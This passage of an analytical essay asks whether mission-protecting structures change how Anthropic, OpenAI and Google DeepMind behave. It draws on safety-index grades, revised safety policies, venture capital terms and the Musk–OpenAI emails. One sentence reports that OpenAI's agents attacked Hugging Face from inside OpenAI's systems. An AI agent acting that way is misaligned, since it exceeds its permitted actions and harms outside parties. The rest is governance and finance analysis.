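The conclusion that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of financial interest is too strong, because Anthropic lost a contract and risked far more by refusing the Pentagon's terms. In *Coming Soon* (2026), which announced the report two weeks before its release, Lévesque made the milder claim that structure alone doesn't force AI companies to live up to their missions. That is much easier to defend, because it requires only examples of companies that put money first despite their structures. Neither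 claim shows that the structures had no effect, since three companies can behave alike even if one would have behaved worse without its trust or nonprofit.

### Google DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind has no mission structure, but its leaders tried to get one. After Google bought the London company in 2014, DeepMind's managers negotiated for years for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had considered a legal form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google had called off the talks that spring. DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with, because they had already sold the company and relied on Google for money and computers. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, adopted their structures before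 they took most of their investors' money.

DeepMind is a better comparison than most ordinary companies because its founders had worries like those of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, but failed to get the structure they wanted. If structure matters a great deal, DeepMind should have drifted further from its mission than the other two.

Different company structures didn't obviously lead to different conduct on military work. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, when a nonprofit board still had full control of the company and investors' profits were capped.

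### An independent ranking of safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the companies more systematically. In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is 4 points, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

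The table leaves out Mistral, which is French, and three Chinese companies. All four scored below 0.9.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | PBC with a trust | PBC under a nonprofit | Ordinary corporation | Ordinary corporation | Ordinary corporation |
| Overall | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
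| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The two companies with mission structures ranked first and second out of nine. In a random order, that would happen one time in 36, so luck is a poor explanation. But the ranking partly measures structure itself, because one of the four governance indicators is "Company Structure & Mandate". A company can earn marks for having a trust that has never done anything.

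OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is small. It is one step ahead in governance and in two of the other five areas, and the two companies have equal grades in the remaining three. DeepMind's lead over Meta is much larger, although both are ordinary corporations without mission structures. Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is firmer than OpenAI's, since Anthropic has higher grades in four of the five areas other than governance.

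The earlier editions had similar results. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic got a C in the first index, while OpenAI and DeepMind each got a D+. OpenAI got this grade even though its nonprofit had more power then than it has now. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, soon after its restructuring, but the drop means little because it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

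Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts share its worries. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalizes companies that let others download and adapt their models. These objections affect the level of the grades more than the order of the top three, none of which mainly releases models that way. The experts' heavy dependence on what companies publish is a bigger problem for comparing conduct. Four companies, including xAI, didn't answer the questionnaire. Anthropic publishes a great deal, so some of its lead may reflect openness more than caution.

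The experts warn against taking companies at their word. They judged that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their companies' business practices and lobbying. They also criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" despite its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company's published safety commitments are useful evidence because outsiders can compare one version with the next. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

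Suppose a new model is so capable that it needs protection against theft by a foreign government, and that protection would take a year to build. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to wait unless it used an exception for cases where competitors were going ahead without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, that level of security is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic can continue without it, though it has promised to publish regular reports that explain its reasoning and assess the overall risk.

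Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it hoped, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes another defect in the old policy. A company that must stop when its model crosses a line has a strong reason not to find that the model has crossed it.

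Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic let people believe the old promise was binding and that it will largely grade its own progress, and they think it should push harder for regulation if competition is really the obstacle.

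The change looks more like drift than Anthropic's account suggests, because it removed the commitment that could have required the most sacrifice and added reports that require comparatively little. But Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor's better ones if the burden is similar. It also refused the Pentagon's terms two days later. The same leaders, under the same structure, gave up one principle and took a large risk for another in a single week, so the structure can't have decided both.

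Under the new policy, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little to the danger competitors already create. This approval right brings the trustees much closer to a release decision than their power to elect directors does, but it comes from a policy that Anthropic has already rewritten several times.

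### OpenAI's revised rules

In April 2025 OpenAI added to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the overall level of risk had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

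Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel call this kind of revision, at OpenAI and elsewhere, moving the goalposts. They also want OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the staff who review dangerous capabilities, and to assess the risks of wide internal use of a model before allowing it. In July, after the panel's early June cutoff for evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own systems, which made the second recommendation look prescient.

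The criticism of OpenAI goes beyond the framework. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had advised it to rebuild its lost safety staff and keep its nonprofit controls strong. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. A company can move such work elsewhere, so the count alone doesn't show that OpenAI does less of it. OpenAI's mission statement also no longer includes the word "safely" or describes the organization as "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors. In an article for The Fletcher School, Alnoor Ebrahim interprets these changes as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. OpenAI still describes safety as part of what its mission requires.

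### Why the promises weakened together

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Only two of the four companies have mission structures. All four have moved in the same direction despite their different owners and boards, so the most likely cause is something they share, and the most obvious candidate is their rivalry.

The new conditions may also make the promises lapse at the same time. Three companies might each promise to keep an expensive safeguard for as long as their competitors have something equivalent. If a fourth company, which never made any promise, releases a similar model without the safeguard, all three may drop theirs without breaking their word. The least careful serious competitor therefore sets the standard, and the trusts and nonprofits at the other companies have no power over that competitor.

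The companies' calls for restraint are just as similar. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Each made this support conditional on other leading developers, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify. In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority power to impose sanctions.

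The companies still differ in who could stop a release. The index's experts found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power in writing. This power could matter a great deal in a crisis, even if it has made little difference to published policies.

### Why a few companies cannot settle the question

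Anthropic's better grades may come from its founders rather than its structure. People who worry about AI are more likely both to choose an unusual legal form and to run a careful company under any form. Fan and Nguyen, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, note that safety concerns motivated the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. PYMNTS's *Humanity-First Corporate Structures Highlight AI’s Growing Mind-Body Problem* reports that Anthropic's founding team had run safety and policy work at OpenAI and borrowed from its corporate structure. The two companies are therefore not independent tests of how structure affects conduct.

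DeepMind helps with this problem because its founders wanted a mission structure but failed to get one. But unlike the others, it has a parent company, Google, that can pay its bills out of advertising revenue. Suppose a mission structure raises a company's safety score by half a point and dependence on outside investors lowers it by half a point. OpenAI has both and DeepMind has neither, so if they were equally well led, they would get the same score. The effect of OpenAI's structure would be hidden because it offset the pressure from investors. The scores would also be equal if neither factor mattered, and three or four companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

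The structures are also too new to show whether they affect conduct. Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect most of the board only since February 2026, and OpenAI's present arrangement is little more than a year old. Much of the conduct cited for or against these structures happened before they were fully working. Many of OpenAI's leaders stayed the same through its restructuring, but its spending, its competitors and the law all changed over the same period, so comparing its conduct before and after would not isolate the effect of the structure.

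Evidence is hardest to get about decisions that nobody took. If managers know that the trustees would object to a product, they may never propose it. A structure that works perfectly would therefore look the same to outsiders as one whose trustees never object to anything. Outsiders can also wrongly credit a structure for caution that the managers wanted anyway. Interventions can also go unreported. The Ben & Jerry's board says it saved a factory in 2008, but the public learned of this only because the board later sued the parent company.

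### What would count as evidence

The most convincing evidence would be documents written at the time showing that the mission's guardians overruled managers or investors, even though doing so hurt the business. For example, OpenAI's safety committee might halt a finished model over the executives' objections while a competitor took the customers. Or Anthropic's trustees might refuse to approve a risk report, leading the company to hold the model back. Anthropic's delay in training its next model, announced in November 2026, does not meet this standard because the chief executive presented it as the company's own choice.

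One such case would prove that a structure can bind a company. It would take several to show that structures do this reliably, including some in which the guardians' view was unpopular with the staff. The evidence against structures would be equally strong if guardians knew about a decision that plainly damaged the mission, had the power to stop it and did nothing.

A change of leadership would be especially informative. If Anthropic's founders left and more commercially minded successors kept an expensive safety policy only because directors chosen by the trust insisted on it, the founders' character could no longer explain why the policy survived. The same goes for OpenAI if a new chief executive wanted to weaken its safeguards and the foundation refused.

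Board discussions are normally secret, so even a clear case might stay hidden. Lévesque expects stock market listings to reduce the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to give shareholder activists and other outsiders new ways to hold companies to their commitments, because securities law requires listed companies to disclose more about what they do. At Anthropic, disclosure will probably help more than shareholder votes, which the founders can usually defeat. The company could easily go further by publishing, after a suitable delay, every request for the trustees' approval and their answer.

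## How venture capital works and what it needs from a company

Lévesque traces the similar conduct of the leading AI companies to their constant need to raise money. The people who supply the money have obligations too. A young technology company usually gets its first large sums from a venture capital firm, which buys shares in risky new companies with other people's money, much of it from pension funds, university endowments and charitable foundations. At the price of Anthropic's stock market listing, the venture firms Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of its shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Matt Murphy, a partner at Menlo, said the firm's job was "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments".

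### From a pension fund to a start-up

A venture firm raises money in separate funds, each usually lasting ten years, with a possible short extension. Pension funds and other investors promise a sum at the start and pay it in as the firm finds companies to back. The firm typically buys most of its stakes in the first few years and spends the rest of the decade helping the companies grow and selling its shares. Start-ups rarely pay dividends, so the fund depends on exits, meaning sales or stock market listings that turn its shares into cash.

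The firm's managers typically charge a yearly fee of about 2 percent of the fund and keep about 20 percent of its profits. On a $500 million fund, ten years of fees would total $100 million and leave $400 million to invest, though many firms lower the fee in later years.

Investors commonly hope a fund will return about three times its size. If this one returns $1.5 billion, the profit is $1 billion. The managers keep $200 million of that, and the investors get $1.3 billion for their $500 million. If the average dollar stays invested for seven years, they earn about 15 percent a year. A pension fund could instead have bought ordinary listed shares and sold them whenever it liked, so it wants a considerably higher return for locking its money away in companies that mostly fail.

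### Why every company has to look enormous

By the time a start-up is sold or listed, later investors have usually reduced an early fund's stake. If the fund owns 15 percent of its companies when they exit, they must be worth $10 billion in total for it to receive $1.5 billion. Suppose it put $20 million into each of twenty companies. A successful fund might end up like this:

| Result | Number of companies | Value of each at exit | Total received by the fund |
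| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fails completely | 10 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Returns the fund's money | 6 | $133 million | $120 million |
| Does well | 3 | $400 million | $180 million |
| Succeeds spectacularly | 1 | $8 billion | $1.2 billion |

One of the fund's twenty companies supplies 80 percent of the money returned. Weiss calls this pattern of returns the bedrock of startup finance. Even lenders to startups typically ask for the right to buy some shares, so that a few big successes can make up for the loans that are never repaid. The fund's managers can't tell in advance which company will be the big success, so they want all twenty to look capable of reaching $8 billion.

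A sound but modest business doesn't fit this model. If a company reliably earned $10 million a year, a buyer might pay $100 million for it, and the fund's 15 percent would bring in $15 million, less than the $20 million it had invested. A company that took twenty-five years to be worth $8 billion wouldn't suit the fund either, because the fund would have closed long before then.

A profit cap also suits venture funds poorly. If each investment could return at most ten times its cost, the big success would bring in $200 million instead of $1.2 billion. The fund would then get back exactly $500 million, with no profit after ten years. A cap of 100 times, like the one OpenAI gave its first investors, would make no difference here, because even the big success returned only 60 times the investment. At this early stage, a cap low enough to change what investors want is also likely to drive them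 away. Weiss expects venture investors to refuse capped shares for this reason, and employees to demand higher salaries if their shares are capped.

The managers' share of profits can also make them prefer bigger gambles than the pension funds would choose. Suppose nineteen of the companies have together returned $300 million, and a buyer offers $1 billion for the twentieth. Its founders could instead rush out a new product, with a 10 percent chance of making the company worth $8 billion and a 90 percent chance of ruining it.

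| | Accept the offer | Take the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average value of the company | $1 billion | $800 million |
| Average amount the pension funds and other investors receive | $450 million | $400 million |
| Average profit share for the managers | Nothing | $20 million |

If the company accepts the offer, the fund receives $450 million in total, less than the $500 million its investors put in, so there is no profit for the managers to share. The managers do better with the gamble, although it is worth less on average. This calculation leaves out any harm the product might do to outsiders. Managers who want to raise another fund also have to consider their reputation, but returning $450 million wouldn't help it much.

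Venture capital is compatible with a company's mission unless the mission requires the company to grow more slowly or stay smaller. A company that hopes to build the most powerful technology in history could produce the very large returns that venture funds need, and the investors who backed Anthropic accepted its unusual trust. Menlo was set to make more than ten times its money, and its stake alone was worth fifty times the size of the fund in the example.

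### The terms of the contract

Investors set out their conditions in a term sheet, and the negotiations that follow can take from a few days to a year, according to Chicago Booth's *Bargaining Power*. Several of the usual terms affect who makes the decision when the company's mission conflicts with making money.

Venture investors usually buy convertible preferred shares, while founders and staff hold common shares. In a sale, the investors can either take back what they paid before anyone else gets anything, or convert to common shares and take their percentage of the price. Suppose investors paid $60 million for 40 percent of a company. If it sells for $300 million, they convert and get $120 million. If it sells for $80 million, they take their $60 million and leave $20 million for everybody else. They receive $60 million at any price between $60 million and $150 million, so within that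 range they have little financial reason to wait for a better offer or a more careful owner.

Control of the board tends to pass from founders to investors over time. Weiss explains that the lead investor in each large round usually gets a board seat. The founders control the board at first, then share it equally with investors, often with a tie-breaking director whom both sides accept. By the later rounds, investors may hold a majority. The tie-breaking directors are supposed to settle disputes between people who all want a profit, not to protect the company's mission.

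Investors usually also have vetoes over major decisions, such as raising more money. They have good reason to want vetoes, because founders know far more than they do about the technology and about the founders' own abilities. A founder might also favour an old friend's investment firm or accept a bad offer out of inexperience. But investors can misuse a veto, for example by blocking a good offer from a new investor because they want to lead the round themselves.

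Funds also invest in stages. A start-up often raises enough for a year or two, then has to show progress before it can raise more. A safety delay that would cost an established company one quarter's sales growth could make a start-up miss the results it needs for its next funding round.

Finally, investors negotiate power over the exit so that they can stop founders from selling too early and too cheaply, and can force the sale of a disappointing company to put the money into a better one. Many contracts include "drag-along" rights, which let the holders who approve a sale make the others sell too. If a founder wants to give a mission guardian the final say over any buyer, Weiss expects investors to accept this only at a lower share price. For example, if the company's valuation fell from $100 million to $80 million, the existing owners would have to give up 25 percent of the company instead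 of 20 percent to raise $20 million.

Public benefit corporations have been able to raise venture money partly because the form doesn't change investors' profits, vetoes or exit rights. A profit cap or a guardian with power over the exit takes away something a venture fund relies on.

### When investors take control

*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003), the classic study of venture capital contracts, analysed 213 investments by 14 venture firms in 119 companies. Nearly all the investments used convertible preferred shares. Investors had a majority of the board in about a quarter of them and founders in fewer, so in most cases neither side controlled the board alone.

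The contracts often made control depend on the company's results. If the company did badly, investors gained full control. As it did better, founders kept or regained more power, and if it did very well, investors gave up most of their control but kept their claim on the profits. Kaplan and Strömberg also found that contracts commonly made founders earn their shares over time and restricted them from working for competitors. A founder who resigned on principle could therefore lose money and struggle to start again.

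Making control depend on results is reasonable when poor results mean poor management. But a company that holds back a product for safety reasons can look just like a failing one. Suppose a contract gives investors an extra board seat if the company hasn't launched its product by June. If the founders miss the deadline because they are fixing a dangerous flaw, they lose power to people who may want to launch at once. Founders have the most freedom to protect the mission when their companies are growing quickly, so they need to maintain that growth to keep their freedom.

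These contracts are more than 25 years old, and sought-after founders have since won much better terms, but the basic forms have lasted and spread beyond the United States. In *How Do Legal Differences and Learning Affect Financial Contracts*, Kaplan, Martel and Strömberg compared American investments with others in 23 countries and found that experienced venture firms used American-style contracts whatever the local law. Firms that used them also failed significantly less often. That may be because better investors choose such contracts, but it still gives other firms a reason to copy them, so a founder probably can't escape the usual terms by moving abroad.

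Anthropic's founders were in a much stronger position than most. Weiss notes that the company raised $124 million in its first round in 2021, when the median for such rounds was $11 million, and $450 million in 2023, when the median for that stage was $25 million. Investors will overlook an unusual structure for a chance to back a famous team. Weiss doubts that an ordinary AI start-up could get the same concessions, and notes that even OpenAI's investors grew more demanding as it needed more money.

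### Who pays for frontier AI

The leading AI companies long ago outgrew the kind of fund described above. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion round, equal to the total capital of 244 funds of $500 million each. The table lists the main sums the two companies raised in 2025 and 2026. The figures for OpenAI's 2025 round come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and the amount for its latest round comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

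| Date | Company | Amount raised | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
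| November 2026 | Anthropic, from its listing and the private sale | $117.6 billion before fees | About $1.5 trillion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion by 12 November | $1.25 trillion |

The total is more than $400 billion, although investors attached conditions to some of it. OpenAI's latest round was still open on 2 December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026). OpenAI will need much more money, because by July it had committed over $665 billion to chips and data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

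Technology companies supply much of this money. Amazon promised $50 billion of OpenAI's March round, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank promised $30 billion each. Together, the three promised 90 percent of the round. Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors with no ten-year fund to close, but they can still press for an exit. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. That gives OpenAI a financial reason to list, whatever its foundation thinks of the timing.

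Anthropic's money came from a wider range of investors. Its May round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also invested (Anthropic, 2026). In November it sold $26 billion of shares privately, and $12.5 billion of that came from earlier promises by Google and the chipmaker AMD. Zinner explains that AMD had agreed to buy shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, so the money was tied to growth from the start.

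Governments are investing as well. Singapore's state investors GIC and Temasek and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX joined Anthropic's May round, and Temasek and MGX had also joined OpenAI's in March. State funds can usually wait longer than venture funds, so they should tolerate delays better. They may also have political aims that conflict with a company's mission, though there is no sign that they have pressed either company to change course.

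At least a dozen investors took part in both the March and May rounds. An investor who owns shares in both companies gains little when one takes a customer from the other, and so has less reason than the companies to want a race. These investors still gain if both companies grow faster.

Even without the ten-year limit, investors still need growth because of the price they paid for their shares. Someone who bought into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion and hoped to triple their money would need it to be worth about $2.9 trillion, or more if it issued new shares, which a careful, modest business couldn't justify.

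Since November 2026, ordinary savers have also owned part of Anthropic. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its public offering for individuals. Public shareholders can sell on any trading day, so they don't need the company to arrange an exit. They influence Anthropic mainly through its share price. Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. The record sale shows that Anthropic could bear any such discount.

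### Whether reform would come too late

If pension funds agreed to longer-lived venture funds, smaller rewards for fund managers and contracts that protected a company's mission, this would do little to change Anthropic, because its early venture investors can now sell their shares on the stock market. OpenAI is still private, but it depends mostly on technology companies and other very large investors, which these reforms wouldn't affect.

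Changing what pension funds and endowments ask for would affect more investments than changing venture funds alone, because these institutions also buy shares directly. For example, the University of California's investment office took part in OpenAI's March round. AI affects pension savers' lives as well as their pensions, but the chain of contracts described above passes on only their interest in returns. If the institutions told their managers to consider both, the instruction could also cover investments in listed companies. The institutions would still own only part of each company, though, and outside shareholders have little say in these companies.

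Reform could matter more for companies that are still small. Menlo has returned more than $1 billion to each of at least six of its investors, according to Dina, and some of that money will probably go into new start-ups. But Somesh Dash of the venture firm IVP told CNBC that he hoped at least six AI companies would go public in late 2027 at more than $10 billion each. Investors in those companies have probably already settled most of their terms, so reform would mainly help founders who haven't yet signed their first contracts.

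Better venture funds might not keep a future rival to OpenAI independent for long. Weiss reports that deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7 percent of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. A founder who started with patient investors and a well-protected mission could still have to turn to the cloud companies once training a competitive model cost billions. Patient early money would help most if founders used the time it gave them to secure protections that later investors couldn't remove, or if they built something that needed less computing capacity.

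## How money, control and rivalry shape founders' choices

Investors who need very large returns have to find founders who will pursue them. Incentives can influence what founders do in three ways: by affecting who gets funded, by rewarding some choices more than others, and by leading to the removal of founders who choose differently. Each calls for a different remedy. Protecting founders from dismissal, for example, won't make companies more careful if investors mainly fund people who already want to grow as fast as possible.

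### Who becomes a funded founder

Founders usually have to give up some control to build a valuable company. In *The founder's dilemma*, Wasserman (2008) called this a choice between being "rich" and being "king". Lew Cirne, the founder of the software company Wily Technology, gave investors three of its five board seats, and the board later replaced him as chief executive. His successor sold the company for $375 million. The founder of Steria, an information technology company, refused outside investors and stayed in charge, but his company grew much more slowly.

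Wasserman's *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) measured this trade-off in 6,130 American technology and life science start-ups that answered surveys between 2005 and 2012. Each company scored one point if its founders controlled the board and another if they controlled the chief executive's job, so scores ranged from 0 to 2. About half the companies answered more than once, so Wasserman could also compare the same company at different times.

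Wasserman reports that each step up in founder control lowered a company's value by 17.1 to 22.0 percent. The underlying coefficients imply a slightly smaller fall of about 15 to 18 percent. At the lowest estimate, a company worth $100 million without founder control would be worth about $73 million if the founders held both the board and the top job. The relationship was especially strong in companies at least three years old. Control may not cause the lower value, since investors may demand more power in companies that already look promising. Wasserman's tests don't assume that the effect runs in one direction.

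The study measured how much companies were worth, not how well they served a mission. A founder might gladly accept a less valuable company in return for the power to protect its mission. But if the company also stays small, it will have little effect on how others develop AI. The most influential companies will then tend to have founders who accepted investors' terms or were so sought after that they didn't have to.

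Attitudes to risk also affect who gets funded. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) quote the investor Josh Kopelman: "I sell jet fuel, and some people don't want to build a jet." They expect very cautious founders to refuse venture capital and use their own or their friends' money, or never to start a company. Only 0.11 percent of companies founded between 1981 and 2005 raised venture capital, yet venture-backed companies made up 47 percent of stock market listings from 1995 to 2018. A small and unusually risk-tolerant group of founders probably runs many of the companies that become important, although these figures don't measure how many mission-minded people stayed away.

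### What investors reward

Even risk-tolerant founders have more to lose than their investors if a company fails, because a venture fund owns parts of many companies, while most of a founder's wealth is in one. Broughman and Wansley argue that investors overcome founders' reluctance to pursue risky strategies by offering them private benefits in return.

In one worked example, a start-up needs $20 million from investors. The founder can choose a careful strategy or a risky one, each with four equally likely outcomes. The investors hold preferred shares, which first return their $20 million and then give them a percentage of whatever is left.

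| Strategy | Company's value if things go badly | Company's value if things go well | Average value | Left to share after investors take back $20 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | $12 million or $20 million | $25 million or $75 million | $33 million | $5 million or $55 million if things go well, otherwise nothing |
| Risky | Nothing | $50 million or $150 million | $50 million | $30 million or $130 million if things go well, otherwise nothing |

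If everyone held ordinary shares, this founder would choose the careful strategy, because it always pays something. With the preferred shares, the founder gets nothing half the time under either strategy, and the risky one pays more the other half of the time.

The founder may still not want to sign such a contract. The founder's shares are worth $30 million on average, but Broughman and Wansley assume that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. On that assumption, the founder would accept a certain $12.75 million in place of the shares, so the risk costs the founder the equivalent of $17.25 million. The investor can reduce this cost to $14.79 million by offering to buy $2 million of the founder's shares early, at a fair price, if the company is doing well. The offer costs the investor nothing on average. An investor known for such offers can win deals without paying a higher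 price for shares, and can also make clear that only founders who take the risky path will get the offer.

Early sales of this kind have become common. Broughman and Wansley cite a law firm partner's 2021 estimate that half of the first two main funding rounds at venture-backed companies included some cash for founders. Adam Neumann took at least $700 million out of the office company WeWork through share sales and loans before its attempt to go public failed. Investors can also promise founders that they will keep their jobs if the company struggles, or help them find new ones if it fails. People outside these deals may bear risks without compensation, for example when a start-up breaks the law hoping to become too popular to ban.

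All this is a theory supported by cases, and Broughman and Wansley don't estimate how much the payments change founders' behaviour. Banerjee and Szydlowski (2023) offer a rival theory in which founders gamble because they fear dismissal. In their model, a founder recommends a risky project even when she knows it will fail, because doing so makes the investor less likely to step in and fire her. Closer supervision therefore leads to more risk-taking. Under this theory, founders whose jobs are secure should be more careful, whereas under Broughman and Wansley's, job security may be part of what founders receive in return for taking risks.

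### When investors remove founders

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2017) studied 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15 percent replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, these companies did worse than the others, but investors often replace founders because a company is already in trouble.

To separate cause from effect, Ewens and Marx used legal changes in 14 states that made non-compete agreements easier or harder to enforce. These agreements stop people from leaving to work for a competitor. Where they became stronger, outside executives were harder to hire, so investors replaced fewer founders, whether or not their companies were doing well. Ewens and Marx estimated that replacing a founder made a stock market listing or an attractive sale more likely, especially if the founder then left the company. The method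 is imperfect because the same laws also affect how easily start-ups hire and keep other staff.

*New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found that, among 4,172 Danish start-ups, those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but grew considerably faster if they survived.

Investors who remove founders may therefore often be right that doing so helps the company financially. This makes removal more dangerous to a mission, because an investor could replace a careful founder while sincerely trying to help the company.

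Founders are removed less often than they used to be. Broughman and Wansley cite a study from the 1990s in which about 40 percent of founders running their companies lost the job within 40 months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, the figure was about 15 percent within four years. Fear of dismissal may still change founders' behaviour, but rewards probably matter more to the most sought-after ones.

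### Wealth, control and rivals at OpenAI

Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, but the case made public emails and private notes from the company's early years. The founders wrote most of them without expecting outsiders to read them, which makes them valuable. They are also selective, because each side in a lawsuit looks for passages that hurt the other.

Before OpenAI opened, its founders worried first about a rival and then about incentives. In May 2015, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. That November, Musk objected to a plan to give staff a nonprofit salary along with shares in Altman's start-up incubator, because it would make their incentives less clear. He suggested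 an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders wanted far more money than donors were giving. They considered creating a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have a majority stake and almost complete control, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote about the choice in private notes that the judge later quoted. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2017 Brockman called the choice "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

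In November, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that if they adopted a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI added its for-profit company in 2019. At the trial in May 2026, Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't given most of it to the nonprofit (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)).

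Musk's side treated the notes as evidence that OpenAI's leaders deceived a donor to get rich. His lawyer argued that by the time OpenAI made a later $10 billion deal with Microsoft, it was operating for the defendants' profit. OpenAI replied that Musk had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit was the next step, and that the real dispute was about who would control it (Michigan Public (2026)). Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that it was hard to see fraud unless somebody had explicitly promised Musk never to create a for-profit subsidiary.

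Musk's own emails support part of OpenAI's account. Shortly before he left in February 2018, he endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI use his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow", and wrote that only Tesla could hope to rival Google (Entrepreneur). That December he told OpenAI, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI said that as a nonprofit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from others (Fortune, 2024).

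The notes show that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth, but not that it decided the matter. Someone devoted to the mission would refuse to let one man control a potentially very powerful technology, but so would someone who wanted control or shares for himself. Brockman may have had both reasons.

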